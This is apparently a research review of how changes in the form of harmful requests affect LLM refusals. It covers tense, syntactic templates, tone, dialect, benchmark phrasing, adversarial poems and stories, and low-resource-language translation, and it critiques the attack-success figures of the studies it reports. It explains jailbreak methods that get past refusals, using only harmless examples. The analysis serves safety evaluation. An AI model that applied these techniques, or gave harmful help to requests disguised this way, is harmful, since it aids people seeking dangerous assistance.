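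When requests were phrased as questions, changing the present tense to the future made almost no difference on two models. Gemma 2 2B answered 12 harmful requests in the future tense and 11 in the present, and GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 37% and 38%. The future tense reduced unsafe replies by 15 points on Gemini 3 Pro and 17 points on Claude Opus 4.5. The rise that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured for the future tense, from 1% to 61% on GPT-4o, probably came from replacing commands with questions and trying twenty times. Both changes also helped the past tense, which had an additional effect of its own.

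The appendix to the 2024 paper repeats the instructions for the past-tense rewrites where it should give those for the future tense, so the paper does not document how the future-tense questions were to be worded. The repetition is almost certainly a mistake made in preparing the text, because the two sets of results differ so much.

### Sentence patterns that models link to a subject

A model may also respond to a much narrower feature of grammar than tense, mood or voice, the exact sequence of word types in a sentence. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) calls a sequence that is common in the training data a syntactic template. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb. If most training questions with this pattern are about geography, a model may learn to give a geographical answer based on the pattern itself.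 In one example, a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but makes no sense.

A template t is suspiciously tied to a subject d when its frequency in texts on that subject, P(t | d), is much higher than its frequency in the data as a whole, P(t). A model that relies on this tie will do well when the template matches the subject and badly when it doesn't.

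To see whether models learn such ties, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples that linked pairs such as Paris and France. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. Afterwards the models completed 92% to 94% of pairs correctly in their original pattern, but only 40% to 51% in a pattern from another type of fact. Replacing a key word with its opposite hardly changed the score when the pattern was familiar. Random words in the right pattern lowered the score to between 13% and 24%, so the pattern alone was usually not enough to produce the answer.

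Shaib and colleagues then looked at refusals. The data for some training tasks, such as exercises in step-by-step reasoning, contain no refusals, so a model might learn that requests with those tasks' sentence patterns never call for one. They tested OLMo 2 7B Instruct on 1,000 harmful requests, 40% of which it refused when they were unchanged. They then added an instruction from a reasoning or mathematics task before or after each request. They also tried versions of each instruction that used synonyms, opposites or random words of the same types, and a paraphrase with different grammar. The table gives the percentage of requests that the model refused.

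| Added instruction | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 2.5 | 12.9 | 48.1 | 65.2 |
| Synonyms | 35.7 | 38.2 | 25.1 | 66.2 |
| Opposites | 19.5 | 25.9 | 18.9 | 49.4 |
| Random words | 21.5 | 54.9 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Paraphrase | 34.9 | 27.1 | 54.5 | 78.5 |

The reasoning instruction in its original wording almost eliminated refusals when it came first. The mathematics instructions raised the refusal rate in eight of ten cases. The paper's individual figures clearly show these increases, although its text describes the mathematics instructions as a weaker way of reducing refusals and its summary of the largest changes marks two increases as decreases.

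The evidence that grammar caused the drop is mixed. The version with synonyms has the same pattern of word types as the original, so it should have worked about as well if the pattern caused the drop. But it lowered refusals by only about 4 points, compared with 37.5 for the original. Random words in the same pattern lowered refusals by 18.5 points, more than synonyms did, which is hard to explain by either grammar or meaning. The model may have responded to the exact words of a training task, and unexpected text at the start of a prompt may disrupt refusals whatever its grammar.

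Adding an instruction also changes what the user asks for, so this is a mixed attack rather than a purely form-based one. The original reasoning instruction gives the model another task to perform on the request, and the model may do that task without either refusing or providing the harmful help. Shaib and colleagues show some harmful replies, but their table counts only refusals. Testing unrelated instructions of similar length, and scoring all the replies for harmful content, would show how much of the drop in refusals is due to the sentence pattern.

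## Do tone, dialect and everyday style affect refusals?

Style affects refusals less predictably than grammar does. In an early test, technical vocabulary made all eight models more compliant, but slang, dialect and misspellings made some more compliant and others less. A frightened or curious tone gets harmful answers more often than an angry one, though it usually also hints at why the user is asking.

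### Slang, jargon and misspellings

In SORRY-Bench, an early test from 2024, Xie and colleagues rewrote 440 unsafe commands on 44 topics in each style. A request for a bread recipe might become "Outline the procedure for fermenting and baking a wheat dough" with technical terms, or "Tel me how to bake a lofe of bred" with misspellings.

The team fine-tuned a small Mistral model on human labels to classify whether each reply gave substantial help. Its classifications agreed well with human labels that were not used in training (Cohen's kappa was 0.81), and half of those labels were for replies to altered requests.

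The table shows how often each model complied with the plain commands, as a percentage, and how many points each style added or removed.

| Model | Plain command | Question | Slang | Uncommon dialect | Technical terms | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | +2 | +12 | +14 | +19 | +5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | −1 | +3 | +6 | +15 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | +2 | +5 | +3 | +10 | +8 |
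| Llama 3 70B | 35 | −1 | +9 | +10 | +10 | +1 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | −1 | −4 | −4 | +17 | +12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35 | −8 | −4 | −1 | +13 | −2 |
| Mistral 7B | 67 | −13 | −11 | 0 | +16 | +2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68 | −11 | 0 | +12 | +8 | +1 |

With 440 requests, a change of three or four points could be chance, but the rise with technical terms is too large and too consistent to be. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which o3 answered a question about igniting pyrotechnics when it read like an engineering exercise. Specialist vocabulary may change more than the style of a request, because it may suggest that a professional is asking.

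The plain commands already had high success rates, partly because the 44 topics include some that many models treat as acceptable, such as legal advice. This may also explain why questions had so little effect here, although they clearly helped in Klerings and colleagues' tests. Compliance fell by more than two points only on Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat. Mistral and OpenChat already obeyed about two thirds of the commands, so there were fewer refusals for a change of form to remove.

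### Eleven tones of voice

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote each of 512 requests from three collections of harmful prompts in eleven tones, from polite and flattering to angry and threatening. They tested the rewrites on 16 models, including Grok 4, GPT-4o mini and open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

They changed the tone of the requests in two ways. A template put a fixed sentence or two in the chosen tone around the unchanged request. For the contextual rewrites, GPT-4.1 reworded the whole request. GPT-4.1 also judged the replies.

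Success rates rose for every model on every collection. The largest rise was from 7% to 64.5%, for contextual rewrites of HarmBench requests on Llama 3.2 3B. On the same requests, GPT-4o mini went from 9% to 28%, and Qwen 2.5 72B from 1.5% to 7%. Contextual rewrites did better than templates in 39 of the 48 comparisons. Panda and Rai suggest that these rewrites are harder to tell from harmless messages because they sound more like ordinary writing.

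However, these figures appear to compare the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of the eleven tones with the share that succeeded in one try of the plain request. The paper's rates for single tones are much lower. The table gives them as percentages, with the plain rate averaged over the 16 models.

| Tone | MultiJail | JailbreakHub | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.9 | 32.1 | 10.4 |
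| Curious | 6.9 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Fearful | 6.9 | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Kind | 6.7 | 11.3 | 12.2 |
| Sad | 5.2 | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| Polite | 4.4 | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| Flattering | 5.1 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| Desperate | 4.0 | 11.4 | 4.7 |
| Angry | 3.9 | 10.7 | 4.4 |
| Threatening | 3.2 | 9.7 | 2.8 |
| Scolding | 2.6 | 10.4 | 2.7 |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.7 | 10.6 | 2.3 |

On HarmBench, only the curious, fearful and kind tones succeeded more often than the plain request, and only by two to three points. The hostile tones succeeded clearly less often. On JailbreakHub, where about a third of the plain requests succeeded, every tone had a lower success rate. The paper doesn't explain this drop, which is so large that the single-tone rates may have been calculated differently from the plain ones.

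If the rates are comparable, changing the tone mostly affects which requests get through. In the fearful tone, 9.7% of HarmBench requests succeeded after failing in the plain wording, but about two thirds of those that had succeeded in the plain wording failed. This helps an attacker who tries all eleven tones, because refusal in one tone is a weak predictor of refusal in another. Zhou, Yao and colleagues saw a similar pattern with paraphrases and translations.

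Two people labelled 400 replies to check the judge, GPT-4.1, which agreed with them on 92.5%. All 400 were replies to plain requests, so GPT-4.1 may have been less accurate on replies to a frightened or flattering user. The study also used only harmful requests, so it did not measure over-refusal.

### Is a frightened tone only a style?

A frightened tone also gives the model information about the user. "I'm nervous about asking this, but how do I bake a loaf of bread?" suggests that the user is reluctant, while a curious version suggests that the user wants to understand baking and may never bake anything.

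The templates also added content to the original request. In the fearful one, the user asked not to be judged. In the kind one, the user appealed to the model's kindness and claimed to need its guidance. These additions make the prompts closer to persuasion than to a pure change of form.

Persuasion can be far more effective than style. Xie and colleagues tested five persuasion techniques in SORRY-Bench, including logical appeals and endorsements from an authority. These techniques raised GPT-4o's compliance by 52 to 65 points, compared with 19 for technical terms. But giving the model a reason to comply isn't always enough. Threats were among the least successful tones Panda and Rai tested, even though their template had the user warn that they would switch to another AI model.

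The contextual rewrites changed the grammar as well as the tone. In Panda and Rai's example of one request in all eleven tones, the angry version keeps the direct "tell me how". The fearful version asks how someone could do the act if they wanted to, and the curious, kind and sad versions also use the conditional. Those last four tones were the most successful on MultiJail and HarmBench, and the conditional was the most successful form in Klerings and colleagues' tests of grammar. We can't tell from one request how common this was, but some of the apparent effect of fear may come from the conditional.

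Researchers could separate the effect of a stated motive from that of an emotional tone by comparing a prompt that states a motive in neutral words with one that sounds emotional but gives no motive, keeping the grammar of the request the same in both.

In *A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) made harmful requests sound like a learner's questions. Each request got past refusals in an average of 16.5 of 22 models. This is a borderline case of a style change because it also changes the request's stated purpose.

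### The style of the benchmarks themselves

Benchmark requests have a style of their own. Many begin with a phrase such as "Write a tutorial on" or "Create a list of". Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, measured how much this ordinary wording adds to success rates. They had GPT-4o cut each request down to a core phrase, using only words that were already there. "Create a list of healthy breads" would become "healthy breads". They then calculated

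ASR inflation = ASR for the full request − ASR for the core phrase

They sent 2,134 requests from seven benchmarks, including AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, to 36 models, both in full and as core phrases. The full requests succeeded more often on 32 of them. The Mistral models had the most inflation, followed by DeepSeek, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-4o mini. Gemma and Llama models had little, and some of them answered the core phrases more often. Inflation had no significant correlation with a model's size or release date. Two other judges gave similar results.

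Xiao and colleagues argue that benchmarks therefore overstate how often models comply with harmful intent alone. But shortening a request to its core phrase often makes it less complete. "Healthy breads" contains no instruction, so the model may reply with a definition or ask what the user wants. The shortening also removed content. One of the paper's examples lost the condition that the method must need no special tools, and another changed from a request to write a script that does something into an order to do it.

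The nominalised phrases that worked well on Gemma 2 2B also had no command verb, but they kept words such as "instructions for", which suggests that the missing task matters. So ASR inflation probably combines the effect of style with the effect of asking for something specific. Anyone who wants harmful help will ask for something specific, so the rate for full requests is the more realistic of the two.

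In a smaller experiment that controlled style better, Xiao and colleagues added six fixed styles to 50 core phrases and averaged the change over all 36 models.

| Style added | Average change in ASR (points) |
|---|---|
| List | +1.5 |
| Code function | +3.5 |
| Legal document | +5.1 |
| Poem | +10.2 |
| News story | +13.4 |
| Shakespearean English | +28.7 |

Asking for a list, probably the most common of these formats in everyday use, made almost no difference. All six additions are instructions about how to write the reply, so they change more than the form of the request.

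### Writing in a dialect and stating an identity

A dialect can suggest where a user comes from or which group they belong to, even if they never mention it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared writing in a dialect with stating an identity. They gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B 2,219 harmless sentence openings based on Wikipedia, on subjects such as politics and religion, and asked for a one-sentence response to each.

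In three versions of the prompt, the user wrote in standard English and described himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In three others, the user gave no identity and wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English. The sentence openings stayed in standard English.

Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to do the task in 1,743 replies, but only 38 of these were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt.

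| Version of the prompt | Evasions by Gemma |
|---|---|
| Says he is Black | 630 |
| Says he is white or Singaporean (two versions together) | 848 |
| AAVE, no stated identity | 116 |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 |

Gemma evaded about 29% of the prompts in which the user said he was Black, and a much smaller share of those written in AAVE or Singlish. Haq and Saldías call the lower figures for these dialects a "dialect jailbreak". But most of the gap comes from the self-description, because Gemma evaded standard English prompts with no stated identity slightly less often than AAVE prompts. Stating an identity made Gemma evade more often whichever identity the user gave, and most often when he said he was Black.

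Singlish got fewer evasions than standard English. But the researchers used only one instruction per dialect and wrote it with help from a language model, so a detail of the wording could explain the difference. The sentence openings were harmless, so the experiment measured over-refusal and can't show whether a dialect gets harmful requests past a model. Many of the evasions also look like confusion about an unfinished sentence.

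In tests, harmful requests written in dialect have mostly had low success rates. *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026) used a language model to translate 50 harmful requests into Shanghainese and Cantonese. Plain translations succeeded 0% to 4% of the time on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner, about the same as the English originals.

*ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) reports similar rates of unsafe replies to 500 harmful prompts in Arabic dialects. Across seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates ranged from 0.2% to 4.6%. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with a human annotator on only 77.7% of 242 replies, so small differences between the models mean little.

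A low rate in a dialect shows the dialect's effect only when compared with the rate for the same requests in the standard language. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison possible in *SalamahBench*, which has 8,270 harmful prompts, each in Modern Standard Arabic and in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. They tested models built for Arabic, including Fanar 2, ALLaM 2 and Karnak 1.

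The effect of dialect depended strongly on the model. The models that were safest in the standard language were mostly still the safest in dialect, but a model's results in the standard language did not predict whether dialect would make it more or less safe, or by how much. Dialect could also make a model less safe in one category of harm without this showing in the model's average.

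## Why do poems and literary prose get past refusals?

Turning harmful requests into verse raised their average success rate from 8% to 43% in a test of 25 models in late 2025. The most likely reason is that a poem replaces the explicit words that models have learned to refuse, but the evidence comes from a small experiment on one model. Stories and mock scholarly texts have had high success rates too, but they also give the model a task to perform, so their results don't show the effect of style alone.

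Most of this research comes from Icaro Lab, a collaboration between Sapienza University of Rome and the company DEXAI. Its researchers got the idea from machine-optimised strings. Federico Pierucci, a member of the lab, said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that the researchers wondered whether poetry could surprise a model in a similar way.

### Twenty handwritten poems and 1,200 converted prompts

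Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments for *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. For the first, they wrote 20 poems in English and Italian about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. Each poem sets a short scene and ends with one explicit instruction. In a harmless sample they published, a baker guards a secret oven, and the last lines ask how to make a layered cake. They sent each poem once to 25 models from nine developers, and 62% of the replies were unsafe. The rate ranged from 24% to 84% depending on the poem.

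The second experiment used 1,200 English prompts from AILuminate, 100 in each of its twelve hazard categories. DeepSeek-R1 turned every prompt into verse in a single pass, with five of the handwritten poems as examples. The same 25 models then answered each version once. The ASR rose from 8.08% for the prose to 43.07% for the verse. It rose in every category, by 25 points for sexual content and 45 points for privacy violations.

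The second experiment is the better test because it has a baseline. For the first, the paper gives no results for the 20 handwritten requests in plain prose, so readers can't tell how much of the 62% is due to verse. Each model also answered only 20 poems, so a single reply changes its rate by 5 points. The team may have kept only the poems that worked best, since they are labeled the "top 20" in the heading of one results table.

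The paper's text and tables disagree in places. The introduction states that verse raised success rates up to three times, while the abstract says up to 18 times. The tables support the higher figure for one model, Qwen3 Max, and show an average increase of about five times. The text also gives the Claude models a success rate of 45% to 55% on the handwritten poems, but the table shows 10% to 45%. The text describes the weakness as uniform, but verse slightly lowered the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5.

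An ordinary paraphrase has a much smaller effect. When Zhou and colleagues paraphrased harmful requests by machine-translating them into another language and back, the share of unsafe replies changed by between −5 and +2 points, depending on the model. Two of their five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also in the poetry study, where verse raised the share of unsafe replies by more than 56 points. The two studies used different requests and judges, but that could hardly explain so large a gap, so verse must change something about a request that an ordinary paraphrase doesn't.

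### How the team judged the replies

Three open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and the majority decided. Refusals counted as safe. Instructions, technical details and substantial advice counted as unsafe, as did willing engagement with a harmful request, so a friendly reply with no usable content could count as a successful jailbreak.

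Five people checked 600 of the roughly 60,000 replies. Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between these people and the judges but give no figure for it, overall or for verse alone. Replies to poems may be harder to label because they may discuss the poem as well as answer it.

The team argues that its judges applied a high threshold for calling a reply unsafe. They flagged 8% of replies to the prose prompts, compared with 20% in MLCommons' own evaluation. But the two evaluations used different judging systems, and the comparison covers only prose, so it does not show how the judges treated verse.

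All three judges were also among the 25 models under test, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had also written the verse. This overlap could favour some models, but it probably didn't produce the main result. The rate rose by 54 points on DeepSeek-R1 and by more than that on seven other models, four of which came from developers that hadn't made any of the judges.

### Does the poem still make the same request?

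Many poems add a scene to a request and replace its plain words with metaphors, so they change more than its form. A request about a baker and an oven could be about baking or something else, and the model has to infer which.

Icaro Lab's researchers replied to this point in WIRED's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025). They called the change of style modest and said that "the harmful content remains visible" in the poems. Each handwritten poem ends with an explicit instruction, which supports their claim. For the converted prompts, the team checked whether each poem still belonged to its original hazard category and discarded fewer than 1%. But this check would miss a poem that asked for something different within the same category.

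*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the lab, gives more reason for doubt. It includes what appear to be the instructions DeepSeek-R1 received for the conversion. The instructions were to preserve the original intent, but also to disguise the request and make the poem ask for practical guidance. Not every prompt in a safety benchmark asks for practical guidance. If a prompt asked only whether homemade bread is cheaper than shop bread, a poem asking how to bake a loaf would be a new request, much more likely to get a recipe. Some of the rise from 8% to 43% may come from such changes in what was asked.

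Sorokoletova and colleagues also tested 20 poems next to prose versions of the same requests. These are probably the 20 handwritten poems, since they cover the same four kinds of harm. According to manual labels, seven of the poems and six of the prose versions got unsafe replies from the open-weight model Qwen3-14B. With so few pairs, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, and other models might have reacted differently. Still, on this model, most of the poems' success seems to have come from requests that also worked in prose. But when the same model was given the converted prompts, 10.4% of its replies to prose and 46.9% of its replies to verse were unsafe.

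DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the converted poems, so they reflect one model's style. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that another writer or style might give different results. The handwritten poems succeeded even more often, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on DeepSeek-R1's style, but they had no baseline for comparison, so they can't confirm this.

In *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, 2025), the linguistics researcher João Queiroz also objected that the poetry study treats being a poem as a single property and doesn't separate metre, rhyme, line breaks and figures of speech. More complex or unusual prose might have worked equally well. Despite its title, the essay reports no experiment in Portuguese, so it remains unclear whether verse works in that language.

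### The dispute over the unpublished poems

Icaro Lab did not publish the poems because it considered them too dangerous. Its researchers told WIRED that the attack was probably easier than people might think. Matteo Prandi, a co-author, told The Verge that the method was something "that almost everybody can do", as Futurism reported.

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, on his blog, Schneier on Security, that the team should release its data. Without the poems, outsiders can't check whether the requests kept their meaning, which is the main doubt about the results. Withholding the poems also gives limited protection if almost anyone can write similar ones. The team does have a reason for caution, since a tested set would save an attacker the work of finding out which poems succeed on which models.

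The lab has since become somewhat more open. In January 2026 it offered controlled access to material from its next study to researchers with a legitimate interest, saying it would decide case by case. In May it published the conversion instructions and parts of several poems.

A reader of Schneier's blog also passed on a criticism from the writer David Gerard, who regards the paper as marketing because most of its authors work with DEXAI, which sells AI ethics services. This commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a good reason to want another group to replicate them. The nearest independent evidence, Xiao and colleagues' test of a poem style, is weak because their instruction asked for the reply in verse.

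### Folktales and mock scholarship

In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) replaced verse with stories. They wrote 40 short cyberpunk tales containing harmful material and asked models to analyse the plots. The analysis used the method of Vladimir Propp, a Russian scholar who argued that folktales share a fixed set of 31 events, such as the hero's departure or the villain's defeat. In a harmless version, an apprentice might learn a lost bread recipe from an exiled baker, and the model would have to explain what she learned.

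The average success rate was 71.3% across 26 models, which were the 25 from the poetry study and Gemini 3 Pro. The paper is unclear about which tales this average covers. The table of results by model is for all 40 tales, but three other tables have the same average and are labelled as covering only the ten most successful. Those ten should have a higher average than the full set, so at least one label is probably wrong.

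The tales differ from a plain request in several ways at once. They add characters and a setting, they put some of the harmful content in the prompt, and they come with a request for analysis. The study didn't test the same requests in plain prose, or the same analysis on a plainly written text, so its success rate can't be compared directly with the 43% for verse or attributed to the tales' style.

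Bisconti and colleagues think the tales exploit both weaknesses described in *Jailbroken*. The unusual style leads to mismatched generalisation, and the request for analysis creates competing objectives, because the model has a respectable task and can treat the harmful material as part of a story. When models refused, they rarely pointed out the harmful content. They usually declined the analysis in general terms or gave a minimal reply, which suggests that some refused because the prompt looked strange.

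*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used DeepSeek V3.2 to rewrite AILuminate prompts in five ways, none of them verse and each with its own task.

| Kind of rewrite | Style of the text | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tales | Cyberpunk story | Analyse the plot |
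| Semiosphere | Bureaucratic jargon | Translate it into clear language |
| Hermeneutics | Fragmented text | Reconstruct the hidden meaning |
| Scholasticism | Archaic theology | Settle a debate |
| Stream of consciousness | Rambling memoir | Psychoanalyse the writer |

On the 31 models, the direct prompts succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewrites about 55% on average, ranging from 36.8% for the stream of consciousness to about 65% for scholasticism. The team measured a baseline this time, so something in the rewrites clearly weakened refusals.

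Galisai and colleagues designed the tasks to compete with refusal, so the benchmark measures the combined effect of style and task. To separate them, researchers could test the same task with a plainly worded text, and the same unusual text with a direct question. The memoirs did worst of the five, although they were the closest to the experimental, Joyce-like prose that Queiroz had suggested might be even more effective than verse because it is harder to recognise as literature. Strangeness alone therefore doesn't seem to determine how well a text gets past refusals.

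The judging probably widened the gap between the direct prompts and the rewrites. The three judges saw the reply but not the request, and had instructions to label the reply unsafe when in doubt. A reply counted as safe only if it refused, explicitly or implicitly. A long discussion of an invented theological debate leaves much more room for doubt than a short refusal of a direct prompt, even if nobody could use the discussion to cause harm. Galisai and colleagues do not report how often people agreed with the judges, so it is hard to tell how much of the 55% was harmful help.

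### Which parts of a poem matter?

At the end of 2025, Pierucci told DW that the team did not know whether verse, rhyme or metaphor was mainly responsible for getting past refusals. Sorokoletova and colleagues investigated this with an ablation study, in which researchers remove one part at a time to see what depends on it. They used Qwen3-14B with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

The team listed poetic devices, including alliteration, unusual words, inverted word order, rhyme, metre, stanzas and imagery. For each device, and for some combinations, they took 30 poems and the 30 prose prompts the poems were based on. They removed the device from poems that had got unsafe replies and added it to prose that the model had refused. If one device were responsible, removing it should have made the model refuse most of those poems, and adding it should have eliminated most refusals of the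 prose.

No device came close. On average, a change altered the outcome, in either direction, in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 unsafe replies into refusals. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 34%, but even at 34%, most of the poems would still work without rhyme.

Adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe replies. After examining these seven cases, the researchers concluded that the cause was a change in vocabulary, not the rhyme itself. To make the lines rhyme, they had replaced words that typically trigger a refusal with synonyms.

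The team then tested vocabulary. Moving the explicit harmful terms from the prose into the poems consistently changed whether the replies were safe, but exchanging more neutral words did not. The paper gives no counts for these two tests, so the size of the effect is unknown, but vocabulary was the only feature that the team found to have a consistent effect by itself. The result also fits the past-tense attack, which succeeded less often on requests with conspicuous words.

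Metaphor has a less certain role. In one example, a poem about a cyberattack, adding or cutting purely figurative passages made no difference to whether the poem worked. It also kept working after the team removed several features of its verse form, and Qwen refused only when almost nothing poetic was left. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that many small irregularities add up until the model stops refusing. But metaphor is also one of the main ways a poem avoids explicit words. Removing the last metaphors may have made the request more explicit as well as less poetic, so this example can't show which change led Qwen to refuse.

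A cleaner experiment would vary the verse and the vocabulary separately, giving four versions of each request. For a bread recipe, they might look like this.

| | Plain words | Veiled words |
|---|---|---|
| **Prose** | Tell me how to bake a loaf of bread. | Tell me how pale dust, once wet and warm, becomes the thing that breaks a fast. |
| **Verse** | I've flour, yeast and water, salt and heat; / now tell me how to bake a loaf to eat. | Pale dust and water, warmed, begin to climb; / now tell me how to raise them, step by time. |

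If vocabulary explains the effect, both versions with veiled words should succeed about equally often, and verse with plain words should do little better than the original command. If verse matters too, the poem should do better than the prose with either plain or veiled words. Researchers would also have to check that models understood the veiled versions, since a reply about actual dust would not be a successful jailbreak. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that the smallest models in some families may have resisted their poems best because they had difficulty with metaphor.

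### What attention patterns can predict

Sorokoletova and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-14B to see whether it processes poems differently. The model has 40 layers, each with 40 attention heads. Whenever it produces a new token, each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the preceding tokens. The larger a token's weight, the more it influences that head's output.

The team recorded these weights while the model wrote the first 50 tokens of each reply, and condensed them into 72 numbers per prompt. Each number is the average attention that one group of layers paid to one type of word during one part of the reply:

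3 parts of the reply × 4 groups of layers × 6 types of word = 72

The six types were figurative language, the harmful request itself, scene-setting, technical terms, function words such as "the" and "of", and punctuation (including line breaks). The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a property of a prompt or its reply from the 72 numbers. They kept each poem and its prose original together, so that a probe for verse could not train on one and be tested on the other.

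| What the probe had to predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether the prompt was verse or prose | 98.5% |
| Whether the reply to a prose prompt was safe | 67.3% |
| Whether the reply to a poem was safe | 65.8% |

Guessing would be right about half the time in each case. The attention patterns therefore contained almost complete information about the form of the prompt but only a weak signal about the safety of the reply. More complex classifiers did no better on safety. The weak signal is a little surprising, because the model had usually begun to refuse or comply by the time it had written 50 tokens.

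Sorokoletova and colleagues infer that the model registers literary form, but largely separately from how it detects harmful content. On this view, poems don't get past refusals because the model mistakes them for something else. The evidence that it registers literary form may be weaker than the 98.5% suggests, because the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts. Each head distributes a fixed total weight, so a longer prompt tends to leave less for each token, and the 72 numbers are averages per token. The probe may therefore have been distinguishing long prompts from short ones. A comparison with prose of the same length would settle this.

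The low accuracy on safety shows that these 72 averages are poor predictors of whether the model will refuse, but averaging may have hidden a few important heads. The decision may also depend mainly on other parts of the network, where researchers have found a refusal direction. The team proposes looking there for a similar direction that represents poetic style. If weakening it made the model refuse harmful poems again, that would be much stronger evidence that the style itself interferes with refusal.

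## Are models easier to jailbreak in low-resource languages?

In 2023, models were clearly easier to jailbreak in low-resource languages. GPT-4 engaged with 53% of harmful requests in Zulu but only 1% of the same requests in English. Several commercial models now refuse most direct translations of harmful requests, although some still give more harmful answers in African languages than in English. Small open-weight models refuse far less in low-resource languages, but often because they don't understand the request.

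Researchers define high- and low-resource languages differently. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Languages with a share above 1% are high-resource, and those below 0.1% are low-resource. By this measure Bengali is low-resource, despite its hundreds of millions of speakers. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) uses a classification that puts Bengali in the middle group. Averages for "low-resource languages" can therefore cover quite different languages.

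### GPT-4 in 2023

Yong and colleagues translated the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages with Google Translate. They sent each translation once to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and translated the replies back into English. People then labelled each reply. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Language | Engaged with the request | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 99 | 0 |
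| Hindi | 7 | 92 | 2 |
| Bengali | 13 | 81 | 6 |
| Guarani | 16 | 18 | 66 |
| Hmong | 29 | 5 | 67 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43 | 45 | 12 |
| Zulu | 53 | 17 | 30 |

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of the four low-resource languages, which gives the attacker four tries at each request. If success in each language had been independent of the others, the rates in the table would have produced a combined rate of 84%. For a single translation, the fair comparison is between 53% in Zulu and 1% in English.

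GPT-4 seldom refused in Hmong or Guarani, but most of its replies were unclear. It often named the language or translated the request into English instead of answering. Even the successful replies were less detailed than those Yong and colleagues got with AIM, a role-play jailbreak in English. Souly and colleagues later got poor replies in Scots Gaelic, so GPT-4 probably gave useful help with harmful requests in that language well under 43% of the time.

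Deng and colleagues found a smaller effect with MultiJail, a set of 315 English requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies, averaged over three languages in each group.

| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.6 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 10.2 |

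Both models gave unsafe replies about three times as often in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, much of this gap came from Bengali, where 28.3% of replies were unsafe. The other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, averaged 8.3%, which is below the average for the medium-resource languages.

The two studies used the same version of GPT-4 and got similar results for Bengali, 13.3% and 12.7%, even though their requests differed. Their overall figures probably differ so much mainly because Yong and colleagues included languages, such as Zulu, in which GPT-4 was much worse at refusing.

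An attacker who did not know the language could use machine translation. When Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations with machine translations, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average rate of unsafe replies rose slightly, from 10.2% to 11.2%.

They also added AIM, in English, to the translated requests, which raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's unsafe rate in Swahili from 7.9% to 83.5%. But AIM also raised the English rate from 0.6% to 72.1%, so most of the increase came from the role-play.

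### More harmful replies and less relevant ones

A low-resource language can make a model less likely to refuse and also less likely to understand. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, measured these two effects separately. They had GPT-4 label each reply as harmful, harmless (a refusal) or irrelevant, and calculated

harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all replies

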